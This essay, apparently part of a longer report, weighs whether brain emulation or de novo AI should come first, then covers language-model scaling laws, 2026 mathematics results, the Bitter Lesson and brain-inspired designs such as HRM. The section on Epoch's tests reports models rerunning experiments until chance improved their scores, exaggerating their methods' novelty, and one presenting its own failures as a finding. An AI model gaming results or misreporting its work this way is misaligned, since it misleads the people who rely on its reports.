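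The advice is consistent with the 2009 poll, because someone can hope that emulation comes first and still expect that deliberately pushing for it would do harm.

A reader asked whether the argument about timing would also count against accelerating de novo AI. A member of the institute agreed that it would and said the institute itself recommended against doing so. The general policy is differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive first. The institute could still support particular topics in emulation or de novo AI, as long as they helped safety more than they hastened AI. The reader thought there might be more such topics in emulation, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory for fear that it helped unsafe AI as much as safe AI.

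### When a push would pay

The disagreement is easier to follow with numbers. Let V be the chance of a good outcome after each kind of AI comes first, and let q be the chance that a push ends in emulation rather than neuromorphic AI. If de novo AI would otherwise come first, the push pays only if

q·V(emulation) + (1 − q)·V(neuromorphic) > V(de novo).

The workshop's figure for de novo AI was 14%. If the figures for emulation and neuromorphic AI were, hypothetically, 30% and 5%, the condition would become 0.30q + 0.05(1 − q) > 0.14, which simplifies to 0.25q > 0.09, so q would have to exceed 36%. Emulation would then be more than twice as safe as de novo AI, but a push with a one-in-three chance of reaching it would still make things worse.

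The answer depends on how bad neuromorphic AI would be and on timing. If neuromorphic AI's chance of a good outcome is 10% rather than 5%, the push is worthwhile once q passes 20%. If the push makes AI arrive sooner and the lost preparation time lowers both chances of a good outcome by three percentage points, to 27% and 2%, q has to exceed 48%.

A push could also achieve nothing because de novo AI arrives first anyway. That possibility lowers the stakes but doesn't change the threshold, because the outcome is then the same with or without the push, apart from the wasted money. People disagreed mainly about q, and nobody had a good way to estimate it.

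### Bostrom's second transition

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a further difficulty, which concerns what happens after emulation succeeds. Eth summarises the argument, and it has four main premises:

1. Neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous of the three kinds. It would be messier than de novo AI, which makes it harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits.
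2. Progress towards emulation is often progress towards neuromorphic AI as well.
3. De novo AI can ultimately become more powerful than emulation, because the structure of the brain does not limit it. People would therefore have to go through a dangerous transition to de novo AI even if emulation came first.
4. If de novo AI came first, emulation might follow later, but it would not bring a comparable new danger, because something more powerful would already exist.

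Bostrom concluded from the first two premises that promoting de novo AI might be better even for somebody who considers emulation safer. The other two premises are reasons against emulation even if a push for it is certain to succeed, because the route through emulation has two dangerous transitions and the direct route has one.

Bostrom gave his reasons for the second premise in The Conversation. He thought a perfect emulation might keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but a cruder technique would probably come earlier and produce a distorted, roughly human mind. He expected the research to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it achieved even that.

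The two-transition argument is weaker than it first appears, because the chance of surviving the arrival of de novo AI may differ between the two routes. The invented 30% for emulation could be the product of a 75% chance of surviving the arrival of emulations and a 40% chance of then surviving the arrival of de novo AI. If emulated researchers were no better than people at the second step, its chance would be 14%, and the chance for the whole route would be 0.75 × 0.14, or about 10.5%, which is worse than the direct route's 14%. The two routes break even when emulations raise the chance at the second step to about 19%. Bostrom's argument therefore succeeds only if emulations would be little help in making AI safe, or if their own arrival would be very dangerous.

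Eth thinks emulations would be a great help in building safe AI. If a team of clever, ethical emulations with plenty of time could not do it, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed. Emulations could also supply training data. An AI might learn human values from people's behavior and feedback, and emulations could produce both much faster. Eth expects the first step to be fairly safe as well, because brains tolerate small errors, psychologists know how to screen for antisocial tendencies, and billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. The last reason is weak, since none of those billions can copy themselves or run 1,000 times faster than the rest.

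Bostrom himself preferred enhancing human intelligence biologically to pursuing either emulation or AI first. In The Conversation he called this perhaps the most attractive option, for example through genetic engineering, because more competent people would then oversee the arrival of AI. He accepted that it might bring the transition forward. At the 2011 workshop, the prospect of an earlier arrival had tipped the balance against emulation, but Bostrom was willing to lose some time in exchange for better overseers, and the case for emulation first depends on the same trade-off.

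### Which part of the research to speed up

Supporters of emulation do not have to speed up every technology it needs. In a blog post called "Bad Emulation Advance", Hanson divided the requirements into computing power, brain scanning and models of cells, and argued for advancing the cell models, ideally at the expense of faster hardware. An emulation cannot run until all three are ready. Sandberg used the same idea in a simple computer model of when emulation might arrive, where one condition is enough computing power to simulate the brain in sufficient detail.

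The order affects how suddenly emulations arrive. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and everyone can watch the price fall. If the cell models come last, fast computers will already exist, and whoever finishes the models could run many emulations at once.

This advice conflicts with the fear of neuromorphic AI, because good models of how neurons process signals are probably among the most useful things emulation research could give somebody building a brain-like AI. People who fear a sudden arrival of emulations should want cell models early, but people who fear neuromorphic AI should want them late and prefer to fund scanning. Even scanning might not be safe to fund, since developers could train artificial networks to imitate large recordings of brain activity.

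The conflict came up in May 2014 over a small donation. OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm with 302 neurons, was raising money online. With 11 hours left in the fundraiser, *OpenWorm and differential technological development* reported its author's $250 pledge, prompted by Hanson's post, and asked whether to give more. A note added later said that funding the project might be a bad idea after all, because of the risk from neuromorphic AI.

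OpenWorm's coordinator replied that better cell models would also help doctors diagnose diseases and repair tissue. The coordinator added that the project published its results openly, and that if the public did not fund such work, private groups probably would and might keep the results to themselves. The writer considered the medical benefits small compared with the effects of a technology that could transform society.

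Another commenter thought the idea of danger came from films. The commenter argued that cell simulation would lead to a gradual transition rather than a sudden superintelligence, and that starting early would make it more gradual still because the hardware would be weaker. The commenter also argued that programming an AI to avoid causing suffering requires knowing what suffering is in the brain, and therefore requires neurobiology. The writer answered that a gradual transition is not necessarily safe if people are gradually acquiring a weapon they cannot aim.

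A third view was that the question was too hard to be worth a donor's money. Emulation research might speed up other kinds of AI, and other causes had benefits that more clearly outweighed their risks. OpenWorm was also tiny compared with the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which the commenter put at $3 billion. This was probably the most sensible advice for someone donating $250, though it didn't settle what a government should do.

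Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) examined the coordinator's point about openness. They argued that open research would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if computers are unavoidably insecure. An emulation is a file, so a thief could copy it and have one captive worker or thousands. They tentatively favoured open science and open-source software because they saw some reasons to think good security is achievable.

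### The case for nanoscale probes

Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation much more than it would help neuromorphic AI, and proposed nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside and between the cells of a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought emulation could work without them. Their plan was to image the structure of a dead brain with many automated microscopes, study the behaviour of neurons in separate experiments, and refine the models until they worked.

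Eth doubted that this would capture enough. Neurons compute within their branches and axons as well as in their cell bodies. They also respond to about 200 less common signalling chemicals and can influence one another without a synapse. They may behave differently in a dish than in a living brain. An emulation would have to get such details right, while someone building a neuromorphic AI could skip them or invent substitutes. Probes would therefore remove an obstacle that mostly affects emulation.

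The probes would still help neuromorphic AI to some extent, and Eth concedes that they would favour it over de novo AI. But he argues that emulation and neuromorphic AI have so much in common that they would probably arrive close together, so a modest advantage could change which came first. De novo AI is so different that it would probably arrive at a very different time, and the probes would be less likely to change its place in the order.

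If neuromorphic AI is 30 years away and emulation is 33, and probes bring them forward by 5 and 10 years respectively, emulation would arrive first, in 23 years, and neuromorphic AI in 25. But if emulation were 45 years away, it would still take 35 years with the probes, and neuromorphic AI would arrive first. If de novo AI were due in 28 years, the probes would also have moved neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous kind, from second place to first.

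Eth's case depends on the gap between emulation and neuromorphic AI being small, and his main evidence, that the two technologies resemble each other, is weak. An emulation needs an enormous number of correct details, while Bostrom thought a neuromorphic AI might need only a few more principles, so the two could easily be decades apart. Eth did recommend speeding up emulation only if doing so would not raise the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first.

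He also advised accelerating protective technologies rather than trying to slow dangerous ones. Far fewer people worked on AI safety or neural probes than on AI or neuroscience in general, so each extra researcher would make more difference in the smaller fields. Campaigns to slow a field might also drive out its most careful researchers and leave the work to the rest.

Everyone in this debate had to guess which kind of AI would be easiest to understand. Bostrom hoped that a mathematical approach would force programmers to understand what they were doing, and he objected to brute-force methods and neuromorphic AI because neither would require that understanding. Eth described de novo AI as AI built by programmers who devise algorithms for intelligence, and noted that people often saw it as an extension of machine learning. The large trained networks that came first only partly fit that description,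 because their makers devised the training method but cannot read the finished program. Safety researchers had feared much of this about neuromorphic AI.

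## What happened instead: language models trained at scale

Bostrom, Kurzweil and Markram all looked to brain research for at least part of the design of a thinking machine. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are instead language models, which got their abilities from training on huge amounts of text.

### Learning to predict the next token

Training starts with random connection strengths and repeats a short cycle:

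1. The training program feeds the network a passage of text and holds back the next token.
2. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The program calculates the error, or loss, as −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.
4. The program uses backpropagation to adjust every parameter slightly, so as to reduce the loss.

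*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its models usually went through the training cycle 250,000 times, making about half a million predictions each time, or 131 billion in all.

A network can at first reduce its loss by learning spelling and common phrases, but reducing it further takes more knowledge. The token after "the capital of Peru is" depends on geography, the one after "17 × 3 =" on arithmetic, and the name after "the murderer was" on the plot of the whole story. Nobody teaches the network these subjects separately, because training strengthens whatever connections improve its predictions.

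Language models were trained on text rather than built from a blueprint of the brain. People wrote most of that text, so a model can learn a great deal from what human brains produce without any information about how brains work. An emulation would copy the internal processes that cause one person's behaviour, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and may develop quite different processes.

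A network trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI says the data for its model GPT-5.6 came from the public internet, partner organisations, users, and human trainers and researchers.

Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths or coding problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody needs to write out a solution beforehand, so the model can go beyond imitating people.

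### GPT-3

The vision networks that broke through in 2012 showed how well training could work, but they needed photographs that people had labelled and did only one kind of task. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed much broader ability in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes eight versions with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each version on 300 billion tokens, so readers could see the effect of size alone. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with size, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

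The largest version could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If a user typed several English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 could give its French translation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as in-context learning, in which the model's parameters do not change. GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tests but not on others.

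GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had a similar design but 1.5 billion parameters and much less of this ability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling model and training data size". OpenAI had enlarged the network and increased the training text from 40 to 570 gigabytes.

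### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues had already measured how loss depends on size. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with plenty of data and long enough training, the loss closely followed

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. Increasing N tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. Going from 100 million parameters to 1 billion lowers the loss from 2.83 to 2.38, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 9% each time instead of 6%. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss requires about 9,000 times as many parameters.

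The returns are therefore small but predictable, and developers could use cheap training runs to forecast the loss of an expensive one. Bostrom and Kurzweil had no comparable trend for progress in neuroscience. However, the equation doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do at a given loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

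"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that a network's shape had little effect on its performance. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is some evidence against the view that intelligence depends on a precise wiring plan. But both networks were transformers, a layout that engineers introduced in 2017, so the result does not show that any layout would work.

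### What Chinchilla corrected

Training a network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 for the prediction and 4 for backpropagation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer of 2005, would have needed more than 35 years to do that much computation.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on size. With ten times the computation, they calculated, the network should grow 5.5 times and the data only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times for the same increase in computation.

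"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network and normally falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and had estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through longer ones. The learning rate was still too high at that point, so shorter runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of their own. Many of the networks Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller than those in the later paper.

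Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with a new equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. E is the part of the loss that remains because text is never fully predictable. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as the network grows and the other as the data grows, so enlarging only the network or only the data eventually stops helping.

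They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of computation as that of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that higher-quality text lowers the best ratio of text to model size. A company that expects heavy use may also choose a higher ratio, training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

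### Computation while answering

Developers have since also scaled up the computation used in reinforcement learning and in answering questions. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Producing each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so writing more steps applies more computation to the same problem, and later steps can build on earlier ones.

Repeated attempts also help if there is a way to check the answers. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 99% chance in fifty. OpenAI now reports GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, because a single score would not show how performance changes with effort.

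In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that four things would keep producing gains through 2028: larger-scale training on text, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time, and software that lets models act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that all four had done so up to that October.

### Mathematics in 2026

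FrontierMath is a set of 300 research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, reports that the best score was 2% at the start of 2025, 24% after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out, and 40.7% at the end of that year. Todd puts it at 94% by September 2026.

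OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could give its models an advantage. But that access cannot explain most of the rise in scores, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, and 88% on a separate, harder tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Open problems are stronger evidence, since their answers can't have been in a model's training data. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new results, which fill 372 papers by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Most of the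 results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

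The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. In Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to extract the proof's ideas.

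Models have also improved outside mathematics. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts that length at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by early 2026.

### Gary Marcus's case that scaling would stall

In the March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall", Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as deep comprehension, so a lower loss might not bring the abilities people want. He added that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, and might not hold forever. Both points are reasonable, and the second is close to what Kaplan and colleagues had written. But neither shows how far scaling could go before it stopped working.

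By February 2025, Marcus had concluded that "pure scaling has not worked" (*The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, 2025). One of his main examples was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 15 times the computation of Grok 2, yet it reported an earthquake in Montana that never happened and could not label the parts of a bicycle.

Those errors are poor evidence against the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for computation, so 15 times as much computation should cut the loss by roughly 13%. A model that improves by that much can still make many mistakes. The errors do count against any earlier promise that the next large model would be reliable.

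Marcus expected computation at answer time to help with some problems for a while, but probably not enough to rescue generative AI. He pointed out that developers were demonstrating it mainly on maths and coding, where they could generate large amounts of verified training data. FrontierMath scores then rose from about a quarter to 94% in about 19 months. Todd also recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

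Marcus was wrong if he meant that AI built on these networks would soon stop improving much. The record does not refute him if he meant that larger networks and more training text would never be enough for AGI, because developers also added other methods to next-token prediction, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. These two methods still use trained networks and more computation, and neither depends on a theory of the brain.

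His point about checkable domains has held up better. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's October results might be a step towards AGI or might depend on Lean and synthetic data in ways that would not carry over to other fields. OpenAI had published too little about its method for outsiders to tell. The next month, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. His description of the Riemann proof is fair, but other results came from a single prompt.

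### Far without the brain route, but not fully general

Language models reached their current abilities without anyone reverse-engineering the brain, though tests on messier tasks suggest that they are not fully general.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run experiments and analyse the results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the testers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

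Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still did not match its results. Carrying out a research idea was therefore difficult even for models that did not have to come up with it.

The test used only one human invention, which its inventors had published because it worked, and it doesn't show how many human researchers with the same budget would have matched that invention. But METR (2026) also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

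Office work shows a similar pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards for human work. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped basic charts from the test and partly automated them because Fable 5.1 had become good enough at making them.

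Language models already do many of the things that people once expected only brain science to make possible. Someone who thinks human-level AI requires understanding the brain can still argue that the abilities these models still lack, perhaps learning from less data or learning on the job, will require it. But this is a much smaller claim than the one Hawkins made in 2014.

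## The bitter lesson as an explanation, and what AI did take from the brain

Language models learned from text with very little built-in knowledge of language or the mind. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods like this usually win out in AI research. His argument also seems to explain why engineers didn't need to reverse-engineer the brain. But the essay never mentions neuroscience, so applying it to brain-inspired design requires an additional premise, for which the evidence is mixed.

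### Sutton's four observations

Sutton bases the lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more and more computation to search and learning.

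Search means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and learning means improving through data or practice. Sutton thinks both methods can keep making use of more computation, however much there is.

He traces the pattern to the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes built-in knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. Suppose expert knowledge lets a chess program play as well as a simpler one while examining a tenth as many positions. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, after five years the simpler program can examine ten times as many positions as before for the same money.

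Cheaper computation alone would not make the expert program lose its lead, because that program can use it too. Sutton's argument therefore also depends on his claim that human knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra computation less useful to them. He adds that time spent adding knowledge takes away from work on methods that scale.

Sutton's first case is the computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching very deeply. Most computer-chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game and were dismayed. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision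 researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but trained networks now do much better without those instructions.

The cases are real, but Sutton chose them himself and did not count counterexamples. The chess case also involved more human knowledge than he suggests. The makers of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, tuned its formula for scoring positions with help from grandmasters.

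### Why the brain is a different case

Sutton argues against building "how we think we think" into AI systems. In his cases, this means introspection and expert knowledge, such as a chess player's account of how to choose a move. Such an account can be wrong about how the player's mind works. Measurements of neurons, by contrast, are evidence about a system that produces intelligence, and they don't depend on what its owner believes about it. Extending the lesson to neuroscience therefore requires the further claim that copying structure from the brain also helps at first, but that the gains later level off.

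Some brain-based plans are consistent with Sutton's advice to build in only methods for making discoveries, and not the discoveries themselves. In 1997, for example, Bostrom hoped to find two or three of the brain's learning rules and let a machine learn the rest from experience. Sutton's argument counts much more against CYC, the hand-written encyclopedia that Bostrom also doubted, than against Bostrom's plan.

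The large brain projects don't fit the four observations either. Markram's simulations never performed an intelligent task, so they had no progress that could level off. His team lacked knowledge of how the brain computes, whereas Sutton's chess experts had plenty of knowledge that eventually stopped improving their programs.

Convolution is a better test of the extra premise, because it came from brain research and engineers used it successfully for decades. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network on a similar plan in 1980, and others later trained such networks with backpropagation. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image. With one 5 × 5 detector, the layer has only 25 connection strengths to learn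 for a 100 × 100 image, compared with 100 million if each of 10,000 units had its own connection to every pixel.

In 2020 Google's *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* tested a transformer with very little of this structure. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images but better after training on hundreds of millions, as the extra premise predicts. However, a DeepMind team reported in 2023 that convolutional networks could match such transformers when trained with similar amounts of computation, so convolution had become unnecessary for large networks but hadn't limited their performance.

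Learning rules that more closely resemble the brain's give the premise little support. They already trailed backpropagation in tests on photographs, so they had no early lead to lose.

Sutton's fourth observation is therefore the most useful here. Cheap computation explains why engineers could succeed without waiting for neuroscience, but not why the plans based on neuroscience stalled. A shortage of knowledge about the brain is a simpler explanation for that.

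### What engineers borrowed

Demis Hassabis made perhaps the best-known case that AI owes a good deal to brain research. He took a doctorate in neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind in 2010, and the company hired neuroscientists as well as engineers. He and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that brain research can suggest new algorithms and network layouts, and can give engineers a reason to persist with a method if the brain turns out to use something similar.

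The artificial neuron is the oldest example. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified mathematical nerve cell in 1943, and the units of today's networks descend from it. Neuroscience was not the only source of such models, though. Stephen Grossberg, another pioneer of neural networks, recalls in *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks* that he knew nothing about neuroscience when he devised his first models. He was trying to explain how people learn lists, and he saw the resemblance to neurons only when he talked to friends who were studying medicine.

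Reinforcement learning came largely from the psychology of animals, which learn to repeat actions that bring rewards. One common version keeps an estimate V of how much reward lies ahead and corrects it by the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received and γ discounts rewards that come later. If an animal expects half a pellet of food and then sees a light that always means a whole pellet, the error is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 (ignoring the discount), so it should raise its estimate. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that cells releasing dopamine signal something very like this error. The discovery encouraged people who already used the method, but it came too late to have inspired it.

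Experience replay has a similar history. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which the company described in 2013 and 2015, stored its recent experiences and learned from random samples of them. This let it use each experience many times and kept it from learning only from what had just happened. DeepMind compared replay to the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, reactivates recent experiences during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had already described the technique for artificial agents in 1992, two years before a well-known study of such reactivation in sleeping rats.

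DeepMind drew on the brain without ever trying to copy it in detail. Hassabis and his co-authors wanted to know what the brain computes and by what algorithms, and considered the workings of its cells less relevant. They contrasted their approach with the Blue Brain Project on this point, and treated resemblance to biology as a guide rather than a requirement. Their approach is close to neuromorphic AI in the loose sense.

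Reverse-engineering the brain depends on the biological account being right, but an idea inspired by the brain can work even if that account is wrong. If neuroscientists decided tomorrow that the hippocampus does not replay memories, the Atari program would play just as well, because its makers had checked that replay improved its scores. Most of what AI took from the brain was inspiration in this sense. Engineers started with a short idea and changed it until it worked.

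Ideas have also travelled from AI to brain science. In *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Gardner writes that backpropagation prompted neurobiologists to look for parallels in real neurons, and describes the later successful networks as "effective but non-neuromorphic". *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats how the brain could carry out backpropagation as an open question. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* credits breakthroughs in AI with much of the recent progress in reverse-engineering vision, movement and language. In these fields, AI supplied models for brain science, the reverse of what Kurzweil had expected.

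### Brooks and Zador reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people design convolution into vision networks so that the networks can recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this too would multiply the computation needed for training many times over. People also choose the network's layout, prepare its data and decide how to train it. In Brooks's view, learning from data still relies on human ingenuity, but applies it to different parts of the work.

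He thought some networks performed worse because they lacked abilities that people have. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they see that the sign is red even when the light changes, and they know that speed limit signs are white.

Brooks is right that engineers still make important choices, but this weakens Sutton's argument less than it seems to, because Sutton did not ask for programs without designers. A network layout that works for almost any text contains much less knowledge than a grammar of English. Experiments with transformers on images also weaken Brooks's main example, since they show that a network given enough pictures can do without most of the structure he thought it would be pedantic to leave out.

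His objections about computing resources have partly held up. He warned that Moore's law was slowing, that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. Most universities can't afford to train frontier models. But companies kept buying more computation even as individual chips improved more slowly, so the slowdown did not stop the scaling Sutton had in mind.

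In August 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more biological case in *A critique of pure learning*. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which allow them to learn rapidly. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must hold a compressed set of wiring rules. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested it as a route to artificial networks that learn quickly.

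Zador and Kurzweil both started from the small size of the genome. Kurzweil took it as a sign that there was not much design to find, while Zador emphasised how much that design does for a newborn animal. Zador's argument is a good reason not to treat a child's learning as a model for training a blank network, but a weaker reason to think AI needs inborn structure. Evolution produced the genome through an enormous amount of trial and error, and training a network on trillions of words may achieve some of the same results, at great expense. His argument therefore matters more to engineers who want a machine to learn from little data than to those who have plenty.

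### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, a small network seemed to show that the brain could still supply a better design. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) called the human brain "a compelling blueprint" for the deep computation they thought language models lacked. The model (HRM) came out of a laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence at Tsinghua University, and its founders believed it could surpass transformers entirely, according to Fortune (2025).

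The design rests on three features of the brain: areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first answer. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, and each keeps a state, which is a list of numbers it can update. In the main experiments it worked like this:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
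2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. The model repeats both steps and then reads an answer from the slow module's state.
4. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another pass, up to 16 times. In training, the model receives a correction after each pass.

A full run therefore takes up to 96 updates. Ordinary backpropagation would go back through all six updates in a pass, but HRM's training went back through only the last two, which saved memory. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" also describes this method as more biologically plausible.

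HRM has 27 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a language model. Wang and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one into the other, then applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They also compared HRM with the cortex of mice. After training, activity in its slow module varied along about three times as many independent directions as activity in its fast one, while the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex was about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational.

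ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then checked which parts of HRM mattered. It reported 32% on hidden puzzles in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which is impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It also changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
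| Go from one pass of the outer loop to two | Up 13 points |
| Go from one pass to eight | Score doubles |
| Train only on the worked examples from the test puzzles | 31%, down from 41% |

The hierarchy, the most distinctive idea taken from the brain, made little difference. Even the 5-point gap may overstate its benefit, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. The outer loop mattered much more, especially during training. ARC Prize also found that HRM identified each puzzle by a label from its training data, so it could not attempt a puzzle without a known label. This seriously limits a model that its developers presented as a step towards general reasoning.

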